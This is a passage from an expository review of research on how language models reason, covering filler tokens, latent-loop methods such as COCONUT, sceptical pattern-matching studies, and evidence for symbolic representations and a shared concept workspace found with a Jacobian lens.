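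Dots therefore add parallel computation but not serial computation. The network can process them all at once, and the last layer's output at one dot doesn't feed into the first layer at the next. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes this kind of padding as expanding "the available workspace". In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a fixed-depth transformer with many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so blank tokens can't get it past the barrier that written steps remove. Running the same layers repeatedly can get it past that barrier, because repetition adds depth.

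Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, either with or without a count such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ran similar tests on models with public weights, and Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models. The results vary widely:

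| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Easy competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nested arithmetic | 16.7% | 18.0% | Greenblatt |
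| GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nested arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |

The gain for DeepSeek V3 on nested arithmetic and the loss for GLM-5 are too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 3 Pro's drop is large enough to distinguish from chance, but its accuracy rose to 68.3% when Greenblatt repeated the problem ten times instead of counting. It is also unclear which models benefit most. Greenblatt found that the weakest models gained little or nothing, while *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models.

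Brauer and colleagues applied the final matrix of each of the two models they tested to the residual stream at every layer and filler position, to see which token would score highest if processing stopped there. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number tended to appear at early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When a model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

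They then tested whether the model uses what is stored at the dots. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the activations at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th place among the model's candidates to 11th, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. The activations at the dots affect the answer but usually do not determine it.

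Another comparison is evidence against treating the dots as silent written steps. For a problem such as "ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?", the intermediate values appeared at the dots in the same order as in a single pass without dots, with earlier values in earlier layers. In a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the dots spread an ordinary pass over more positions. The problem takes only four operations, so the model probably already had enough layers but lacked room to use them reliably.

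Some of filler's benefit may not come from working on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in one model from reading anything before them, filler still improved the model's multiplication in prompts without worked examples, even though those positions could not have computed anything about the numbers being multiplied. Perhaps the filler changed how later positions spread their attention. Baherwani and colleagues also note that filler helps much less than a real chain of thought on the same problems. Extra computation without content therefore explains part of the benefit of written steps, but experiments with filler can't test whether extra serial computation explains the rest.

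### Feeding activations back instead of words

That test requires a model with a loop that doesn't pass through text. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built one called COCONUT in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. COCONUT feeds the last layer's final activation back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would choose a token. This adds as much depth as a written token does, but passes on a whole vector rather than a single word. Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with hidden ones a few at a time.

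*CODI* (2025) uses the same kind of loop with different training. One network learns to solve problems with written steps, as a teacher, and with hidden steps, as a student. Training minimises

*α × teacher's error + β × student's error + γ × mismatch*

where the mismatch is the difference between the teacher's and the student's activations at a key token, and the Greek letters set how much each part counts.

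Hao and colleagues reported that COCONUT did better than written steps on logic problems that require search. They argued that one hidden step can represent several possible next moves, so the model can explore them side by side (a breadth-first search), whereas a written solution has to commit to one. If they are right, hidden steps would be a better medium for reasoning than text.

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this with versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The tasks were following links from a starting point to the right destination and solving arithmetic word problems. Their most useful control was trained on COCONUT's schedule but had fixed, learned tokens in place of the loop. The supposed signs of search appeared in this control too, so they can't be evidence that the loop performs a search.

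Aswal and colleagues then removed the hidden steps from the trained models. On the link-following task, COCONUT's accuracy barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI's stayed at 80.0%. On arithmetic, COCONUT fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI from 41.8% to 25.6%. These falls may partly reflect the fact that the models always had the hidden steps in training. A COCONUT model whose training mixed up the stages instead improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without them. Comparing COCONUT with the control that had no loop is a fairer test of the loop. The control scored 26.4% on arithmetic, about nine points below COCONUT, which is decent evidence that serial computation can help without text. But the model that wrote its steps scored 41.9%, so the loop provided only part of the benefit of written steps.

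Hidden steps can also lose their influence while a model gets better at its task. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed COCONUT through training on the link-following task, in which the model chooses between two destinations. They changed each problem slightly so that the other destination became correct. Over ten rounds of training, accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But among the original problems the model got right, the share where it switched to the new answer after the change fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The model was increasingly finding the answer without using the links it was supposed to follow.

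Jin and colleagues saw the opposite trend on problems with open-ended numerical answers. They trained COCONUT on two versions of the same mathematics problems and replaced all its hidden steps with noise at different points in training. As training went on, the noise changed fewer answers when the model chose between two options, but more when it had to produce the number itself. COCONUT beat written steps only in the two-option version, where the hidden steps mattered least, so its advantage is poor evidence that reasoning in hidden steps works better than reasoning in text.

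These experiments use small models. Jin and colleagues test models with up to one billion parameters, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies both methods to a model with four billion. A larger model might make more use of the loop, or might have enough layers to need it less.

### Three hypotheses at equal cost

Written steps, hidden steps and extra computation usually change together, which makes most experiments hard to interpret. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) treats each as a separate hypothesis and sets out what each predicts when every method has the same computing budget.

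| Hypothesis | What mainly produces the reasoning | Prediction at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latent trajectory | A sequence of activations that hold intermediate results | Changing those activations affects answers even when the text is incomplete or wrong |
| Surface text | The content of the written steps | Changing what a step means affects answers, and meaningless text of the same length does not |
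| Generic computation | The amount of computation, in whatever form | Extra computation alone produces most of the gain |

Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions, illustrated here with the height puzzle. The first is a normal run. In the second, the researcher changes a written step to "Cy is taller than Ana", and in the third she inserts an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In the fourth, she patches in activations that represent the reversed order, and in the fifth she makes a random change of the same size. In the sixth, she only gives the model extra computation, for instance by sampling several answers and taking a vote. She also records whether the activations favour a particular answer before the text states it.

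Wang ran a version of this on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, comparing the best text-based, activation-based and computation-based methods using the same amount of compute. Methods that steer activations did best on school mathematics, beating the runner-up by 1.9 percentage points. Text-based methods did best by 2.3 points on questions that required an explicit plan for looking up facts. Voting and search did best by 3.4 points on competition mathematics, and no method was clearly best on programming. On school mathematics, corrupting the text while keeping the relevant activations also did 4.9 points less harm than corrupting the activations while keeping the text.

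Despite the paper's title, Wang concludes only that the latent hypothesis is the best "default working hypothesis". Even that gives the hypothesis too much credit. The margins are small, and they depend on the rates Wang uses to convert between, say, writing a token and calling a tool. The text-based methods won where Wang had made a visible plan a condition of success, which nearly guarantees that result. Voting and search mostly add more attempts rather than a longer sequence of operations within one attempt, so they are a weak test of whether serial depth is what matters.

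Text and activations also differ in a way that no budget can remove, because a written step can affect the answer only through the activations it produces when the model reads it. So a researcher who edits activations can in principle imitate any effect of the text, and her success does not show that the text had no effect in a normal run. Corrupting the text while preserving the activations is a better test, but it still does not show where those activations came from. In a long proof, the activations may compute each step while the text carries the result to the next, like Levy and colleagues' whiteboard. The latent and text hypotheses would then both be partly right.

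Even if the latent hypothesis were clearly confirmed, reasoning could still be either a separate faculty or internal coordination. Wang's definition allows the relevant activations to be spread over many layers and positions, and it leaves open whether the parts that produce them also serve other tasks. Aswal and colleagues found that the influence of hidden steps is often concentrated in a few directions. Those directions could belong to a separate faculty, but like Kean and Boix-Adsera's directions for syllogisms, they may only carry a result that general-purpose parts computed. To decide between a faculty and coordination, researchers would have to trace the hidden steps back to the heads and neurons that write them, and test whether disabling those parts harms only reasoning.

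## The case that models repeat learned patterns

Tracing a hidden step to particular attention heads makes sense only if the model makes inferences somewhere, and sceptics doubt that it does. They think a model has learned from an enormous amount of text what tends to follow what, and that its output looks reasoned because people who were reasoning wrote much of that text.

In the strongest version of this view, models can learn abstract patterns, such as the usual order of steps in a proof, and fit new problems to them without storing whole answers. On this view, nothing in the network applies a rule because the rule is valid. A model would therefore do well on problems that resemble its training text and fail unpredictably on others, even when the same logic solves both.

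### A fixed map from text to probabilities

Højer's argument that models repeat learned patterns starts from what a language model is. Once training ends, the weights define a fixed function κ, called a Markov kernel, that takes any text up to a maximum length and gives the probabilities for the next token. When the model writes a chain of thought, it only applies the same function repeatedly, each time to a slightly longer text.

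Højer then defines what it would take for the map to respect logic. One condition is that rewording a prompt without changing its logic should barely change the output:

*distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε*

Here *x* is the prompt, *t(x)* is the reworded prompt, and the distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. The other condition concerns rules of inference. If *y* follows from *x* by some rule, the model should almost always continue *x* with *y*:

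*κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ*

If a model gives "Ana" a probability of 95% and "Cy" 5% on the height puzzle, but 70% and 30% when the two comparisons swap places, the distance between the two distributions is 0.25. So ε is at least 0.25, and δ is at least 0.30. Both would be zero for a perfect reasoner. Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, never directly for making ε or δ small, so Højer concludes that any logic in the output only reflects the logic in the data.

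The description is correct, but it proves less than Højer suggests. A pocket calculator is also a fixed map, from key presses to digits, and it gets sums right because of how it computes that map. A language model also has to compute its map, because it could not store it as a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token contexts, more than the number of weights in any current model. The model must therefore generate the probabilities in a more compact way, and a rule of inference is compact. Training that doesn't require a rule can still produce one if the rule predicts the text well. The argument therefore depends on how large ε and δ are in practice.

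### Changed numbers and irrelevant kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) measured something close to ε for school arithmetic. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular test, and turned each into a template in which a program could change the names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each template, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, all requiring the same steps as the originals. They ran 25 models on these tests and let the models write out their working.

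Changing the names in the questions affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Most models also did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into their training data. For GPT-4o the difference was negligible. The gap between a model's best and worst test was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, even though every test required the same steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this variation as a sign of pattern matching. But a pupil who made random slips on a fifth of questions would typically show a gap of about 18 points across 50 such tests. Random errors could therefore produce gaps this large, so the variation doesn't show that the models lacked a method.

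Mirzadeh and colleagues found stronger evidence when they added irrelevant details to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details lowered every model's accuracy, by more than 65% in the worst case. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the extra detail, helped only some models. The team suggests that the training text contained similar problems in which the right step was to subtract. But people also tend to assume that a speaker mentions a detail for a reason, so it is hard to say how unusual the mistake is without scores from pupils.

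### Puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. A simulator checked every move. The paper mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

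On small puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although most of their token budget was unused. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though the model then only had to carry it out.

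A comparison between two puzzles best fits the sceptical view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the model's success depended more on how often a puzzle appeared in its training data than on how many moves the solution took.

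*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human co-author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the study mistakes a limit on how much a model can write for a limit on how well it can reason. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, too many to list within the limit of 64,000 tokens, and a model may stop early for that reason. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so failing to solve them is not an error. The comment adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi is long but repetitive.

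These objections rule out the largest puzzles as evidence but not the smaller ones. The river-crossing puzzle is solvable with three pairs. An eight-disk tower takes 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit, yet accuracy was already close to zero. A small, constant risk of error on each move does not explain this. A model that completes 31 moves without a mistake 97% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, complete 255 moves about 78% of the time. The models of early 2025 therefore became less reliable as solutions grew longer, for reasons that neither paper establishes.

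Outsiders don't know what text large commercial models were trained on, so it is hard for them to tell which problems are unfamiliar to a model. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small transformers from scratch. The models learned to transform strings of letters, for instance by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet or by rotating the string, and to write down the intermediate strings. They were very accurate on problems like those in training, but accuracy dropped steeply when the researchers combined the operations in new ways, changed the length of the strings or altered the format of the prompt. A little extra training on the new kind of problem restored accuracy, which suggests that the models had lacked examples rather than capacity. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought works only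 near the training distribution. But a small model trained on a few operations and short strings can do well in training without learning anything general, so the result may not carry over to models trained on text about a very wide range of subjects.

### Working borrowed from another maze

If a chain of thought only imitates the form of reasoning, the content of its steps might not matter. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling the tokens in these steps "thoughts". They dispute that the prompt and the written steps lead to the answer in any logical way. They don't try to settle whether models reason as people do, which they consider hard to pin down.

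One example discussed by Kambhampati and colleagues is the word "aha", which DeepSeek's researchers presented as a sign of sudden insight in their model R1. When a person says "aha", something in her mind has just changed. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a model has no such inner state, and that its next pass differs from the previous one only because the text is one token longer. They suggest that models write such words because people do. They also dismiss Kim and colleagues' work on voices in the chain of thought as the same kind of interpretation. This is a reasonable objection to counting voices, but Kim and colleagues' steering experiment suggests that the activations behind such words can matter.

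Kambhampati and colleagues' best evidence comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The written steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

*f = g + h*

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Its log of the cells it lists and explores works as a chain of thought in which a program can check every step. Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on 500,000 mazes with the correct logs. They trained others on the same mazes and solutions, but gave each maze the log from an unrelated one.

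| Type of maze in training | Log in training | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, new cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Corridors without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, loops allowed | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls, loops allowed | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

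The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log before a correct solution, yet they usually solved more mazes than the models trained on correct logs. In a smaller experiment, accuracy dipped when the researchers swapped only some of the logs and recovered when they swapped them all. A consistent format seems to have mattered more than correct content. The models trained on correct logs had not learned A* either. A* solves any maze that has a solution, but the model trained on corridor mazes solved no cave mazes.

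Even models trained on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid one and then gave the right path. For the model trained on random walls, 81.1% of correct solutions followed a valid log. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of valid logs to 43.4%. However, the checker rejects a log of thousands of tokens for a single illegal step, and a log with one mistake could still guide the model to the answer.

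That objection doesn't apply to the swapped logs. Like filler tokens, they carry no information about the problem the network has to solve. This supports the view that extra computation does the work at least as much as it supports the sceptics. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves suggest treating intermediate tokens as a learned addition to the prompt, which only has to satisfy

*P(correct | task + added text) > P(correct | task)*

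The added text can meet this condition without meaning anything to a reader. But the explanation can't cover every task. On a long enough list of cup shuffles, a transformer of fixed depth needs to use partial results it has written out, so steps taken from another list should not help. The maze models must have found the path in their activations, and Kambhampati and colleagues' argument doesn't settle whether that process was reasoning.

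### Open problems solved in 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved, in one shot, Paul Erdős's famous 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI systems have since settled other major open problems in mathematics, and computers have checked several of the proofs.

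These results meet a standard set by sceptics. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they stress novelty to exclude remembered solutions. A model could not have remembered the solution to an open problem, because no text it trained on contained one. A proof also cannot pass a computer check just by sounding right, because the program accepts it only if every step follows from the earlier ones.

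Sceptics can still question how a model finds such a proof. Kambhampati and colleagues describe training for reasoning as building a checker's verdicts into the model. A model trained this way might reach a proof by guessing very well, without applying any rule. That may be true, but it is a claim about mechanism, and failures on hard problems can no longer establish it. The other claim left to sceptics is that matching patterns is not reasoning, however well it works, and this depends on how reasoning is defined.

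### Rules of thumb for sums

The best evidence for pattern matching inside a network comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how models including Llama 3 answer short arithmetic problems in a single pass. They used patching to find the circuit involved, then examined its neurons one by one. Many of the important neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when it ends in 8. Neither is enough to pick out 158, but many such neurons together can.

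To test this explanation, the researchers disabled the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum. This did more damage than disabling other important neurons. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than remembering the answers or following an algorithm such as borrowing from the next column. Kisako and colleagues suspected something similar.

A bag of heuristics is pattern matching, but it also fits internal coordination, because many weak contributions add up to the same answer. The two views differ mainly in terminology here. The finding covers only small numbers and immediate answers, and a model that writes out a long multiplication digit by digit might work quite differently.

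### Symbols in the activations

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report something more like a rule in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models groups of three arbitrary tokens that followed a pattern, such as A-B-A, and left the last group unfinished. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "stone green stone", the model should continue "paper cloud" with "paper".

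The researchers identified three sets of attention heads that do this in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, represent each token by its place in the pattern, so that "lamp" and "stone" both count as A. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the earlier groups to predict that an A comes next. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up which token is A in the current group and raise its score. The evidence came largely from patching between prompts where the same tokens had different places in the pattern. If a head represents the abstract place and not the token itself, the patch should change the answer in a predictable way, and it did.

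The tokens are arbitrary, so the model can't be answering from remembered phrases. The mechanism responds to structure regardless of subject matter, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition of inference requires. But recognising which of three items match is about as simple as an abstract rule can be, and the experiment does not show that the same heads handle syllogisms or proofs.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a wider range of tasks. They started from a problem about order. If a network represented "Ana is taller than Ben" by adding up one vector per word, "Ben is taller than Ana" would get exactly the same representation. A symbolic system avoids this by pairing each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role. McCoy and colleagues write such a structure as a vector:

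*representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b*

Each *fᵢ* is a vector for a filler, such as Ana, and each *rᵢ* is a vector for its role, such as the taller person. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, producing a grid of numbers for each filler-role pair. The equation adds the grids, and *W* and *b* convert the total into a vector of the right size.

The researchers fitted this equation to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the equation's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Their largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting sentences. In every layer, they replaced the activations for the part of each prompt that varied. The largest drop in average accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points,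 on arithmetic.

The researchers also edited single parts of a problem. While GPT-OSS was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its position in the equation and added the one for 8. This should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. The 31 types of edit succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. When the researchers edited only the activations at the word itself, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. The network apparently spreads information about structure over many positions.

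McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised a separate vector for each combination of filler and role, such as "Ana as the taller person". They left some combinations out when they fitted the equation, then tried it on them. If the network had no systematic way of combining fillers and roles, the equation would do no better than chance at placing items in roles they hadn't been paired with during fitting. With three such items, it would be right one time in six. It did much better than that on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

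This is compatible with the bag of heuristics, because the equation describes only how the network stores a problem. It adds a separate term for each number, so it contains no term for the product of 3 and −4. Later processing has to compute that product, and could use thousands of rules of thumb to do it. A network can therefore have symbolic representations without a symbolic procedure for reasoning. The researchers also chose the possible roles for each task by hand and used prompts with fixed templates, so nobody knows whether the same equation describes a model halfway through a long proof.

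McCoy and colleagues believe that networks only approximate symbol systems. Part of their evidence comes from a separate decoder they trained to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from the model's own activations and 96% from the equation's cleaner version of them. The model's activations therefore contained the symbolic structure, but with noise.

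In earlier work, networks that had met the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. A network may build orderly representations only for the kinds of combination it has met in training, which would explain how networks could use symbols and still fail in the ways sceptics describe. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that people are also imperfect at applying rules to new cases, and that models nevertheless produce much that is new. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text, so even in 2019 models were not literally repeating patterns.

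### Pattern matching as a source of understanding

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, accept that models match patterns but deny that this counts against them. They replaced most of the meaningful words in various texts with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky*, and asked models to translate the result into English. This left only word order, small words such as "the" and "but", endings such as "-ing", and sometimes numbers as clues. In one longer passage, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which a model translated as "He dragged a spare chair".

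To rule out memorisation, the researchers also used texts published too recently to be in the training data. One was a sports report about an American football player who had made "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned this into 88 receptions for 884 yards and recovered the detail that a team was offering him a one-year deal for $12 million. However, it named the wrong teams and described him as released by his club, when the original described him as underpaid. In another test, the model turned a question about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw into one about the flavouring MSG. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", the model produced a question about whether a Dutch smoked beef counts as raw meat.

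Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain this with a theory of language in which patterns range from fixed idioms to abstract templates such as subject, verb and two objects. Combining several patterns narrows the many meanings that each one allows. They compare this to using the surrounding words to read a blurred one, and trace the idea to connectionist work on constraint satisfaction. This again brings the sceptical view close to internal coordination, because the meaning comes from many partial clues that have to fit together.

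They also argue that everyday human reasoning works in much the same way. Adults who can define an even number sometimes judge 798 to be odd, and people who say that every three-sided polygon is a triangle leave out lopsided ones when picking triangles from a set of pictures. If matching patterns disqualified a system from reasoning, much of what people do would not count as reasoning either.

The translations show that patterns can recover the gist of a text. They don't show that patterns can support valid deduction, because a translation can be impressive despite errors that would invalidate a proof. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas answer that people do not manage long deductions with pattern matching alone, but also rely on numerals, diagrams, mathematical notation and language itself to handle larger and more abstract patterns. A chain of thought might do the same for a model, but only if the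 model uses what it writes, which the maze models did not need to do.

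## Whether reasoning depends on a small shared set of internal concepts

To draw an inference in a single pass, a model has to hold intermediate results in its activations, in a form that later layers can use. Each kind of inference could have its own form, or many kinds could share one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have a shared form, made up of a small set of concepts that the model could put into words. Removing these concepts harmed multi-step inference far more than ordinary text prediction, as one would expect if reasoning were a separate faculty. But many parts of the network read and write the concepts, which fits the view that reasoning is internal coordination.

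*J-Space* (2026) claims that the hidden steps in a model's processing have a common format. Hidden steps had been found before. The paper notes that Anthropic had already traced multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The theory behind the search

The hypothesis comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain consciousness. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Pieces of information compete to enter a shared workspace, which can hold only a little at a time. The workspace broadcasts what enters to all the processors, so the person can talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Only the part of the theory about flexible reasoning matters here. Since the theory combines specialised parts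 with a channel between them, finding a workspace in a language model would not by itself settle whether reasoning is a separate faculty.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Researchers often use the logit lens to see which concepts an activation carries. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer. Brauer and colleagues used it this way on filler dots. The method works only if the middle layers represent concepts in the same way as the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how the layers relate instead of assuming that they match.

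Suppose a researcher makes a small change *d* to the stream *h* at one layer and at position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream *z* at that position and later ones. If *d* is small enough, the effect at position *t′* is approximately

*change in z(t′) = [∂z(t′) / ∂h(t)] d*

The term in square brackets is a Jacobian, a table showing how fast each number in the final stream changes with each number in the earlier one. These rates depend on the prompt. In a question about the legs of an animal that spins webs, strengthening the concept "spider" should make "8" more likely, but in most other texts it won't. To remove such local effects, the researchers took an average (written *E*) for each layer over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions where *t′* is the same as *t* or later:

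*J = E[∂z(t′) / ∂h(t)]*

For example, strengthening one direction might change the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three prompts, and the score for "8" by 4, −2 and −2. The averages are 2 and 0, so the method associates the direction with "spider". To read an activation, the researchers apply *J* and then the model's usual last steps:

*lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))*

Here *norm* rescales the vector, *W* produces the token scores, and *softmax* turns them into probabilities. This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It outputs a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Each word also has a direction in the stream, called its J-lens vector, given by the corresponding row of *WJ*.

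An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer and tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question that requires identifying Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from an early layer, while the J-lens gave "Mars" first. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, explains that a learned predictor picks up everything that usually follows from a concept, whereas the J-lens measures the effect of a tiny change, which leaves no room for further processing. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's request.

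### The size of the J-space

A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. The J-space therefore includes only combinations of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. A program finds the combination closest to a given activation and treats the difference as a remainder.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above chance at a given position. They never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. With the layers numbered from 0 to 100, the J-lens readings make sense from about layer 38 to layer 92. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and readings in the last few layers show the next token instead.

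The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the readings at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When it was given a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared after it had read only the first few. The J-space was evidently representing the category, with many related vectors active at once. Gurnee and colleagues also found some competition for space. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the readings but not in the output. The answer reached the top of the readings in 95% of trials, but in only 72% when the model also had to think about another concept.

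### Replacing a spider with an ant

"The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" should end with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it does appear in the J-lens readings from the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers exchanged it for "ant":

*new h = h + V(swapped c − c)*

*V* contains the J-lens vectors for the two words, and *c* contains the amount of each in the activation. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes it to 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. After this swap at every position, the model answered "6". Later layers must have used the concept to find a number of legs, because if the vector for "ant" only made the model more likely to output that word, the answer would have been "ant".

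| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of the animal that spins webs | spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight to light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| The opposite of "small", in Chinese | big to long | Chinese for "big" | Chinese for "long" |
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 42 to 63 | 49 | 70 |
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21 to 63 | 49 | 133 |

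In the arithmetic swaps, replacing 42 with 63 leaves only the last addition, which gives 70, while replacing 21 with 63 leaves a doubling and an addition, which give 133. The model therefore used 63 differently depending on which number it replaced. This is reasoning by the stricter functional definition, under which a system reasons if it computes an intermediate result and then uses it.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8", so that replacing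 it changes the answer directly. If that were the case, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6".

### What the rest of the activation contributes

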